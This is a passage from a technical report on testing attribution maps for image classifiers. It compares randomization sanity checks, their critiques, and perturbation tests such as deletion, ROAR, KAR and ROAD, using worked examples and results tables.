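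This experiment isn't the only evidence about class sensitivity. When Khakzar and colleagues compared maps for different classes, RectGrad with its usual threshold was no more specific to the class than Guided Backpropagation. Together with the result from Sixt and colleagues, this makes it likely that RectGrad has much the same problem as Guided Backpropagation. The evidence about class sensitivity is firmer than the evidence about random weights, because only the latter depends on the unclear description.

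### Full randomization in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the cascade with more recent methods, using 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. It tests VGG-16, ResNet-50 and an additional kind of network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention.

The study includes only one of this report's main methods, the ordinary gradient. It omits DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, so it can't settle the dispute over RectGrad. It covers gradient × input only through ε-LRP, its near-equivalent on ReLU networks.

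The table gives the similarity between maps from the trained network and maps from the network at the end of the cascade. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation of absolute values, and the second is the HOG correlation.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.134 | −0.003 / 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 / 0.101 | 0.233 / 0.214 | 0.010 / 0.038 |
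| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 / 0.348 | 0.277 / 0.424 | 0.272 / 0.362 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 / 0.340 | 0.224 / 0.351 | not tested |
| ε-LRP | 0.341 / 0.457 | 0.250 / 0.393 | 0.165 / 0.300 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 / 0.069 | 0.020 / 0.072 | not tested |

The results support the original findings for the gradient and Grad-CAM, using measures that don't depend on SSIM. The maps from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP all keep some of the original picture, as we expect from methods that multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference.

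On ResNet-50, the gradient maps before and after "full" randomization have low but nonzero similarity. This randomization covers only the convolutional and linear layers, so the normalization layers, which rescale the activations, keep their learned values. That might partly explain the difference from VGG-16, which has no normalization layers, but it can't be the whole explanation. ViT-B/16 keeps even more of its learned parameters, including part of its attention mechanism, and its gradient maps still change completely.

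The HOG correlation also reveals image structure in maps from methods that don't send any signal backward. KernelSHAP estimates importance by hiding regions of the image and measuring how the output changes. On VGG-16, its rank correlation after full randomization was only 0.075, but its HOG correlation was 0.868. KernelSHAP's regions follow the edges in the photograph, so those edges appear in the map no matter what the network computes.

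The study's main addition is a test of the backward calculation itself. Since a gradient is a sum over paths from the logit to the pixels, two networks can reach similar totals by different paths. *Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a random walk along these paths. At each active unit, the walk chooses a connection with a probability proportional to the size of its weight, and it keeps track of whether the weights so far multiply to a positive or a negative number. At an inactive unit, it stops. If P and Q are the probabilities of a path in two networks, the Hellinger distance between the networks is

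H = √(1 − Σ √(P · Q))

where the sum covers all paths. The distance is 0 if every path is equally likely in both networks and 1 if they have no path in common.

In the four-unit network, replacing the output weights (2, −1, 3, 0.5) with (−1, 2, 1, −1) reverses the sign at every unit except unit 3, so the path to unit 3 is the only one the two networks share. The walk takes that path with probability 3/6.5 = 0.46 before the change and 1/5 = 0.2 after it, so the distance is H = √(1 − √(0.46 · 0.2)), or about 0.83. Unit 3 is inactive, however, so this path never reaches a pixel. If we count only paths that reach a pixel, the networks share none and the distance is 1.

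In the large networks, the distance rose at the first randomized layer and then levelled off near the value for two unrelated random networks. That value is 0.94 to 0.96 for the version that corresponds to the gradient. As in the small example, it stays below 1 because even unrelated networks share some paths that end early at inactive units.

This change does not always show in the maps. The study also applies the idea to a version of LRP that weighs positive and negative contributions separately. On ViT-B/16, this method's paths became as different as those of unrelated random networks, but its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method compared. Across individual images, the change in paths and the change in maps were almost unrelated, with correlations no stronger than 0.19.

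A backward pass can depend heavily on the learned weights and still produce a map that doesn't, because adding up the paths removes that dependence. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that a backward pass that is sensitive to the weights doesn't make the map adequate for debugging, since the person debugging the network receives only the map.

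## What does failing a randomization test prove?

The case against a method that fails the weight randomization test runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a network's prediction must depend on what the network has learned.
2. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so the explanation should change.
3. A similarity measure such as SSIM shows whether the map has changed.
4. The map has hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the network's prediction.

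The main critics of the test accept that an explanation must depend on what the network has learned. But they argue that randomization can leave intact much of what a good map describes, and that similarity scores depend on more than the weights. If they are right, failing the test does not prove that a method is flawed.

### Correct maps that survive randomization

A network with one ReLU is enough to show the problem. Its logit is 2 · ReLU(x₁), so it ignores a second feature, x₂. At the input (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 0). If we replace the output weight of 2 with a random value, 0.7, the gradient becomes (0.7, 0). The two maps have a cosine similarity of 1, and both are correct, because neither network uses x₂.

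Binder, Weber and colleagues make a general version of this argument in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Partway through the cascade, the lower layers still have their learned weights. If those layers don't respond to a feature, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map then gives the feature a score near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more alike.

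As an illustration, they kept the lower layers of VGG-16, up to layer 12, and randomized the rest five times. In the LRP maps, grass, skin and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant, while a golf flagstick and the outline of a fish stayed prominent. This evidence is partly circular because it uses LRP maps to show how much a faithful map should change, and critics of LRP say that its maps depend too little on the upper layers.

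Their theorem about activations is better support, since it doesn't depend on any explanation method. Suppose that every unit in a strong group has an activation at least K times that of every unit in a weak group, and that the next layer's weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit above is positive, the probability that the weak group's total matches or exceeds it is at most

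½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of weak units / number of strong units)

With groups of equal size and K = 10, this probability is about 3 percent. It rises to about 9 percent if the weak units outnumber the strong ones nine to one. The parts of the image that most strongly activate the last trained layer therefore tend to dominate the output even when all the layers above it are random. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained ImageNet networks and found that they were low.

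To extend the result from activations to attribution maps, they also have to show that larger contributions receive larger attributions. They prove this for gradient × input, for one version of LRP, and for Shapley values, a method from economics that averages each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. They don't prove it for Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't multiply its signals by the activations. The theorem is therefore a stronger defense of gradient × input than of Guided Backpropagation.

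The theorem also barely constrains signs. Random weights are negative as often as positive, so about half of the strong units would switch between raising the logit and lowering it. A faithful signed map should therefore change considerably, even if its absolute values don't. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading when it uses absolute values.

Another of their objections concerns skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When they randomized a single layer near the top of ResNet-34, the new logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the old ones. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance travelled through the skip connection. An explanation should stay largely the same when the network's output does.

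This objection is sound against randomizing one layer at a time, but it is weaker against the cascade, which begins with the layer that produces the logits. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues report that the accuracy of two ImageNet networks fell to chance, about 0.1 percent, once that layer was randomized.

### Noisy maps pass easily

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on randomization tests, but better when the researchers blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell.

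The researchers put part of the blame on SSIM. For two patches A and B at the same position in two maps, it is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the score is closest to zero when the covariance is zero, where it is at most C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). If both variances are 0.05 and C₂ = 0.001, this limit is about 0.01.

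Two patches of unrelated noise have an expected covariance of zero, so a method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between rescaled maps. Unrelated maps that average zero have an expected squared difference of 2, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2 in their experiments.

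The gradient's low similarity therefore reflects both its response to the new weights and its own noise, which is a good reason not to count the low score as a merit. This noise doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stay the same, since a clean map that depended strongly on the randomized layers would change too. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but that nobody should use the scores to rank methods that pass.

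### Tasks with two objects

The choice of images can also make maps agree. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that the digit is the only object in an MNIST picture. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it because the rest of the picture is blank. The maps would then match even if the method described both networks faithfully. Most ImageNet photographs have one centred object, so they could cause the same problem.

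Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network looks for and which images the experimenters use for the test. They remedy this by designing tasks in which different networks must use different objects, so that the correct maps are known and differ between networks.

One design used MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the digit and another the addition, each with 99 percent accuracy. For the same picture, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. The ordinary gradient did the same, and both methods gave visibly different maps for a random network.

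They also built a version from small photographs. Each image paired a picture from one group of five classes, such as espresso or banana, with a picture from another group, such as baboon or payphone, in random positions. The label always came from the first group. They trained a ResNet-18 further on these pairs, and it reached about 77 percent accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, both methods then marked only the espresso. Before the extra training, they had marked both pictures, as they did for a random network.

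A third experiment used ordinary digits. Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of about half the training pictures and trained a network to detect the deletion. Even for a complete digit, Guided Backpropagation's map for this network differed clearly from its map for a random network.

These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model entirely, but they don't show that it depends on the whole model, because the networks in each comparison could differ in every layer. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained convolutional layers filter out part of the picture. A network trained only to classify digits can learn to suppress rectangles in those layers, which will remove the rectangle from its map.

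A photograph of a cat and a dog is harder, because a network that recognizes both animals has to keep information about both until its last layers. Yona and Greenfeld could have tested this with a single network that names both the digit and the shape. They also judged all the maps by eye, from a few examples.

### Text, and the effect of the input multiplier

Most randomization tests use photographs. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* compares the Inception image classifier with the language model BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The researchers computed Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the reference, and randomized both networks' weights, starting from the output layer.

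On images, the maps with the multiplier kept the outlines of the photograph. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their SSIM was almost half that of the maps with the multiplier. On text, the multiplier made little difference, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero for both versions.

The researchers explain the difference by how people compute scores for words. BERT represents a word as a long list of numbers, each with its own attribution, and the word's score is their sum. Suppose a word's numbers are (3, 1, 2), and every gradient is either 1 or −1:

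| Network | Gradients | Products | Word's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (1, −1, 1) | 3, −1, 2 | 4 |
| Random | (−1, 1, 1) | −3, 1, 2 | 0 |

The products have the same sizes in both networks, just as the bright pixels of a photograph stay bright. Adding the products up removes this similarity, but an image map preserves it by showing each pixel separately.

The result also depends on the similarity measure, as it did in the original tests. Measured by signed rank correlation instead of SSIM, the similarity of the image maps fell to about zero as soon as the researchers randomized the last layer, with or without the multiplier. By that measure, Integrated Gradients passes on both kinds of data.

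Comparing maps with and without the input multiplier helps show how much of the picture comes from the input, but removing the multiplier also changes what the map measures, from contribution to sensitivity. An outline that comes from the multiplier doesn't show that the backward pass ignores the weights. Guided Backpropagation has no multiplier, so its failure needs another explanation.

### Two revised tests

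Hedström and colleagues revised the randomization test in two ways. Their Smooth test reduces the influence of noise:

1. Make 50 copies of the image and add a little random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for every copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Do the same with the randomized network.
4. Measure the SSIM of the two averages.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this raised the similarity scores of gradient methods much more than those of Guided Backpropagation or LRP with the z⁺ rule, which hardly changed. But the largest difference between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise does make gradient methods look better on the test, as Binder and colleagues argued, but removing it reduced the largest difference by only about a tenth.

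Hedström and colleagues also ran this test by randomizing the network from the input upward, which Binder and colleagues had suggested might work better. This order destroys the learned activations at once, and every method's maps changed more, including Guided Backpropagation's. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

If we start randomizing at the input, though, we no longer learn whether a Guided Backpropagation map depends on the last layers, because Nie and colleagues found that a random first layer is enough to blur the map.

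The Efficient test doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered each map's values are, on the reasoning that a random network has nothing coherent to explain. The values go into 100 bins, and if pᵢ is the share of values in bin i, the map's entropy is

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

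If a trained network's map has eight pixels and four bins, with six values in one bin and two in another, its entropy is 0.56. If the random network's map has two values in each bin, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is about 1.5. A higher score counts as better.

The Efficient test changed the rankings a great deal. Guided Backpropagation moved above gradient methods such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues included random numbers as a control. The control ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and ε-LRP sometimes ranked even lower.

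Entropy doesn't depend on where the values are, which seems a serious weakness. If a map's bright region moved from a dog to a cat with its values unchanged, the score would be zero. Guided Backpropagation may also score well for the wrong reason. A trained network's map leaves out much of the background, while a random network's map reproduces the whole photograph, so the random network's values may well spread over more bins. The high score would then come from the image recovery that critics of the method object to.

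Hedström and colleagues compared the tests themselves by giving each a reliability score from 0 to 1. A reliable test's results should stay stable when the image or the weights are disturbed slightly and change when the disturbance is severe. No test scored above 0.74. In all 16 settings, at least one revised test scored higher than the original, though often by less than the variation between runs.

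Every method they tried changed at least somewhat under randomization, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues consider valid. That version therefore cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

### A method that barely changes

A more recent method comes close to failing even the yes-or-no version, at least for the last few layers. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two networks, g and h, that use only non-negative weights and whose difference is the original logit, f = g − h. The split relies on the identity

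ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For a = 2 and b = 3, the original unit outputs 0. The split network stores 3 and 3, whose difference is also 0, but these two values preserve more information about the unit's inputs. SplitLRP applies the ε-LRP rule to the split network. A related method, SplitCAM, multiplies the split network's activations by rescaled gradients.

Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps. They also ran a removal test and the pointing game on the trained network. In the removal test, a higher score means that removing the top-ranked pixels lowered the class's logit faster.

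| Map | HOG correlation after randomization | Rank correlation after randomization | Removal test | Pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 2.290 | 85.7 |
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1.473 | 87.1 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 0.724 | 0.194 | 2.404 | 83.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 1.851 | 79.7 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 1.715 | 62.9 |
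| Random numbers | – | – | 1.585 | 45.8 |

By both correlations, randomizing the last three layers hardly changes the SplitLRP and DeconvNet attributions. But SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56 for SplitLRP and 0.62 for gradient × input, whose rank correlation was only 0.08. Someone who used SSIM alone would conclude that SplitLRP was more sensitive than gradient × input.

A change of scale might explain this. If a patch's values average zero, multiplying them all by 4 lowers the patch's SSIM with the original to about 0.47, even though the pixels' ranking by value stays the same.

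Zimmermann and Loho attribute SplitLRP's insensitivity to its non-negative weights, which make signals grow so much as they pass down through the network that changes in the last layers become insignificant. Sixt and colleagues' theorem about non-negative matrices is consistent with this explanation, since layers with non-negative weights make different signals converge.

Even so, SplitLRP at layer 7 did much better than random numbers in the removal test, and better than Integrated Gradients, but at layer 26 it did worse than random numbers. On ResNet-18, its best removal score was 0.697, compared with 1.067 for random numbers. Failing the randomization test therefore didn't predict how the maps would do when the researchers removed pixels.

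The two results at layer 7 are compatible. If a photograph has one main object, the features that the convolutional layers extract from it probably matter to the prediction, and a map can rank the pixels in those features well without using the last layers. But the same map would be little help in explaining why the network chose "cat" over "dog", even with a good removal score.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

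Defenders of randomization tests reply that passing was never meant to prove that a method is good. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the cascade as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. This answers the complaint that noise passes. It also does not support ranking methods by their similarity scores, which Binder and colleagues oppose too.

The reply doesn't address the objections to what counts as failing. A faithful map must depend on the learned weights, but a low similarity score after randomizing the top layers is only a sign of that dependence. The gradient of the one-ReLU network is a correct map, yet its score stays high. A high score therefore counts against a method only if the tester also has a reason to think that a faithful map would have changed.

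Yona and Greenfeld design the task to supply such a reason, and Guided Backpropagation then passes the test. They suspect that the condition, even when tested properly, is too weak to choose between methods. Gupta and Arora, whose competitive method passes the original tests, also see a need for checks that disrupt the network less.

Comparing one trained network's maps for two classes avoids the objections to randomization, because it leaves the weights, activations and skip connections unchanged. If the photograph contains an object of each class, faithful maps should differ. Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad did badly on this check in experiments by Khakzar and colleagues. These two methods therefore probably make little use of the last layers, as the randomization test suggests, though that test can't show that their maps are independent of the network.

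## Do the highlighted features matter to the prediction?

An attribution map can change with the class and still highlight pixels that matter little to the prediction. A perturbation test checks for this directly by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the network's score falls.

### Removing features in order

The basic test has four steps:

1. Rank the features of an image by attribution, from highest to lowest.
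2. Replace the top feature with a fill-in value, such as black, grey or random noise, and record the network's score for the class.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the score again, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the recorded scores, including the one for the intact image. The average is approximately the area under the curve of score against share of features removed.

A small area means the score fell quickly, so smaller is better. Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, which contribute 5, 3, 2 and 0 to a logit of 10. Suppose also that removing a patch subtracts exactly its contribution from the logit. One map ranks the patches correctly and another ranks them D, B, A, C.

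| Order of removal | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| D, B, A, C | 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5.8 |

Samek and colleagues, who extended the test to colour photographs, report the area over the curve instead, which is the average fall from the original score:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

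Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals. The two maps score 6.6 and 4.2, and higher is better. Samek and colleagues removed squares of 9 × 9 pixels by filling them with random values, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 percent of the image. They used 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets. DeconvNet scored clearly higher than a random order, and LRP scored higher still.

The gradient's result depended on the photographs. On SUN397 it did worse than a random order, but on MIT Places it did better, at least for the first squares removed. Both are collections of scenes, and the same network classified both, but it had trained only on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs were too unlike the training images for the network's gradients to be very informative.

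All of these tests remove the most relevant features first. If a test removes the least relevant first instead, a good map should keep the score high for as long as possible. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularized a similar pair of measures. Its deletion curve plots the class's probability as pixels are removed, from most to least relevant, and its insertion curve plots it as pixels are added in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas. If the fill-in is the same, insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant pixels first, but in the opposite order.

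Deletion curves with very different shapes can have the same area. The area is 0.27 if the predicted probability stays at 1 until 27 percent of the pixels are removed and then drops straight to 0, but also if it falls to 0.27 immediately and stays there. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27 percent of the pixels must be removed before the network completely stops recognizing the bird, which is exact only in the first case.

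In the four-patch example, the patches don't interact, so a map that does well in one order must do well in the other. Patches do interact in a real network, so the two orders can give conflicting results. The four-unit network from earlier sections also shows that the test uses little of a map. At the input (2, 1), removing either feature alone raises the logit.

| Method | Map | Removed first | Logits recorded | Average |
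|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −0.5) | x₁ | 1.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.33 |
| Gradient × input | (2, −0.5) | x₁ | 1.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 0.5) | x₁ | 1.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.33 |
| DeconvNet | (−1, 3.5) | x₂ | 1.5, 2, 0 | 1.17 |

DeconvNet scores best, although most of the 3.5 it assigns to x₂ comes from a unit that is switched off. The test measures only the order of the features, so a map can score well even if it gets the order right for a bad reason.

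### What counts as removing a pixel?

Removing a pixel from a photograph means replacing it with something else. If the replacements fill the photograph with grey dots or squares of noise, it no longer resembles the ordinary photographs the network was trained on. The network's score may therefore fall because the image has lost evidence or because it is unlike the training images.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, and the original network failed mainly because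 it hadn't been trained on photographs like these.

The fill-in value also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that inserting an oval region on a plain canvas may lead a network to predict a balloon. They therefore start their insertion test from a blurred copy of the photograph, to avoid sharp edges around the inserted parts. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. Samek and colleagues chose random values because they consider a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

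The choice of fill-in can also favour one method. If black is stored as 0, gradient × input estimates the effect of painting a pixel black, so a test that uses black may suit that method better than a test that uses grey. A test that uses black would also rate pixels that are already black as unimportant, however the network uses them, because painting them black changes nothing.

Sarpong and Commey describe staying closer to real data by averaging the score over plausible values of the missing features given the visible ones. This requires a model of how all the features depend on each other, which is hard to get for photographs. An easier precaution is to remove the least relevant pixels first. Khakzar and colleagues did this when they tested PruneGrad in 2019, citing evidence that a random ranking does about as well as real attribution methods when the top-ranked pixels are removed first.

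### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which lets a network get used to the damage before anyone measures its accuracy:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. In every image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
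4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares, here 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, with several training runs for each.

If the map highlights the informative pixels, the new network should do badly, so lower accuracy is better. Keep and retrain (KAR) instead keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, averaged over five networks per setting. The edge filter detects edges without using a network. SmoothGrad-Squared works like SmoothGrad but squares the values in each map before averaging. Both use 15 noisy copies here.

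| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |

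When 90 percent of the pixels were removed, a random ranking lowered accuracy more than the gradient or Guided Backpropagation did. Guided Backpropagation was the worst method in the table at this level, almost 7 points behind random. Hooker and colleagues say that all three basic methods did worse than random at every level, but their figures show Guided Backpropagation slightly ahead of random on all three of their datasets, including ImageNet, when only 10 percent of the pixels were removed. This suggests that its brightest pixels carry some information.

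The methods rank differently in the KAR column. Keeping only the top tenth of pixels ranked by Guided Backpropagation gives an accuracy of 71.03 percent, the best in the table, while keeping the top tenth from SmoothGrad-Squared does no better than keeping random pixels. Removing Guided Backpropagation's top 90 percent, which leaves only its bottom tenth, still gives 70.38 percent. By this measure, the pixels it ranks least important are about as useful as those it ranks most important.

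Part of the reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by their signed values, so strongly negative pixels came last, even though they may lie on the same edges as the strongly positive ones. Squaring the values before ranking removes the sign, and it improved Guided Backpropagation's result by 8.43 points at the 90 percent level. With squaring, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Many people display gradient maps as absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, so the headline result underrates the maps they look at, though those maps still aren't good. SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than squaring alone, and Hooker and colleagues had no explanation for the size of the improvement.

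Other retraining experiments also show that removing the pixels Guided Backpropagation ranks highest leaves much of the predictive information in the image. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks retrained on CIFAR-10 without these pixels kept their original accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. Integrated Gradients did no better. Accuracy fell much sooner with Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs.

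That contrast may be due as much to the test as to the methods. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can learn to fill in scattered holes but not a missing head. A smooth map removes whole regions, while a speckled one leaves enough pixels between the holes for the network to recognize the object. The CIFAR-10 paper tested this suspicion by blurring the maps from one of its own methods, and that method's score rose to about Grad-CAM's level.

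A more basic problem with retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. A perfect map of the horse classifier that relied on a source tag in the corner would highlight the tag. ROAR would erase the tag from every picture and train a new network, which could learn to recognize horses by their shape. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and the correct map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a map's success in this way. They reply that accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal. This helps when the map ranks all the redundant features highly, but a correct map of the horse classifier would not highlight the horse.

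### RectGrad's retraining scores

Kim and colleagues ran both tests on their small CIFAR-10 network. They replaced pixels with a constant value, trained three networks for each method and level, and summarized each curve as an area. The KAR figure is the area over the curve, so lower is better in both columns.

| Ranking | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
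| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

RectGrad came first on both tests, but its lead on ROAR is tiny. The areas are roughly average accuracies, so RectGrad beat gradient × input by about 0.2 percentage points and a random ranking by 1.8.

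Kim and colleagues give these scores without error bars, so we have to guess how much of a gap could be chance. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point between training runs. After averaging three runs at each of five levels, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.18 points (0.5 · √2 / √15). The gap between RectGrad and gradient × input would then be little more than one standard error, which is weak evidence that RectGrad is better. The gap between RectGrad and random would be about ten standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with what SmoothGrad-Squared achieved on ImageNet.

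The KAR gap is much larger. Networks that saw only RectGrad's top-ranked pixels were, on average, about 10 points more accurate than networks that saw random ones, and 5 points more accurate than networks that saw DeepLIFT's. Chance can't easily explain these differences. Kim and colleagues conclude that RectGrad is good at discarding irrelevant features, which is what they designed it to do.

Ties make the comparison harder to interpret. Thresholding leaves many pixels with a score of zero, so once the test has gone through the pixels with positive scores, the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

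An independent test is less favourable to RectGrad. Khakzar and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with a different small network and on Birdsnap, a set of photographs of 500 kinds of bird, with a ResNet-50. RectGrad did about as well as Guided Backpropagation on both datasets, and PruneGrad and Grad-CAM did much better than either. They could still recognize the birds after removing half the pixels by RectGrad's ranking, because those pixels were mostly edges.

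### When the holes give away the answer

Retraining has a problem that the simpler tests don't, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region as well as from the remaining pixels.

Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a grey patch. The patch is on the same side as the object was, so the retrained network gets every picture right by locating the patch. The map therefore scores poorly on ROAR, as if it had failed to highlight the features that matter.

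Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They describe it with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask that records which pixels are missing, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

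The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values once we know the mask. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add if we had already seen the altered image.

In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the mask determines the class, so the second term is 1 bit. The pixel values add no further information about the class, so the first term is 0. The third term is also 0, because the mask is visible in the picture. The total is 1 bit, all from the mask, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

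Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 pictures from the masks alone, without pixel values, to find out how much real masks reveal. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network that saw the full pictures. A small network could also tell almost perfectly which pixels had been filled in with a constant value, so this kind of fill-in does little to hide the mask.

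Leakage lowers a good map's score on ROAR, where the retrained network is supposed to fail, and raises it on KAR, where the network is supposed to succeed. Leakage could therefore have inflated RectGrad's large lead on KAR. If a mask keeps only the outline of a frog, a network could learn to recognize the frog from that shape, whatever colours the pixels had. Training a network on RectGrad's masks alone would show how much of the 10-point advantage comes from their shapes.

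Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills in missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. It estimates each one as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the side neighbours and the diagonal neighbours both have values 6, 6, 3 and 3, the estimate is 18/6 + 18/12 = 4.5. When several neighbouring pixels are missing, each one's equation contains the others, so ROAD solves the equations together. It then adds a little random noise to keep the network from recognizing the averages.

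The change greatly affected how well the tests agree. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods (Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and three averaged variants of each) and compared the rankings from different versions of the test.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, constant fill-in | Rank correlation, ROAD's fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
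| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a constant fill-in, a method's rank in one removal order did not predict its rank in the other. Smoothed Integrated Gradients, for example, was the worst of four variants when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new fill-in, it was the best in both orders. Plain Guided Backpropagation did badly in both. Retraining no longer changed the ranking much, so ROAD omits it and takes less than 1 percent of the time ROAR takes.

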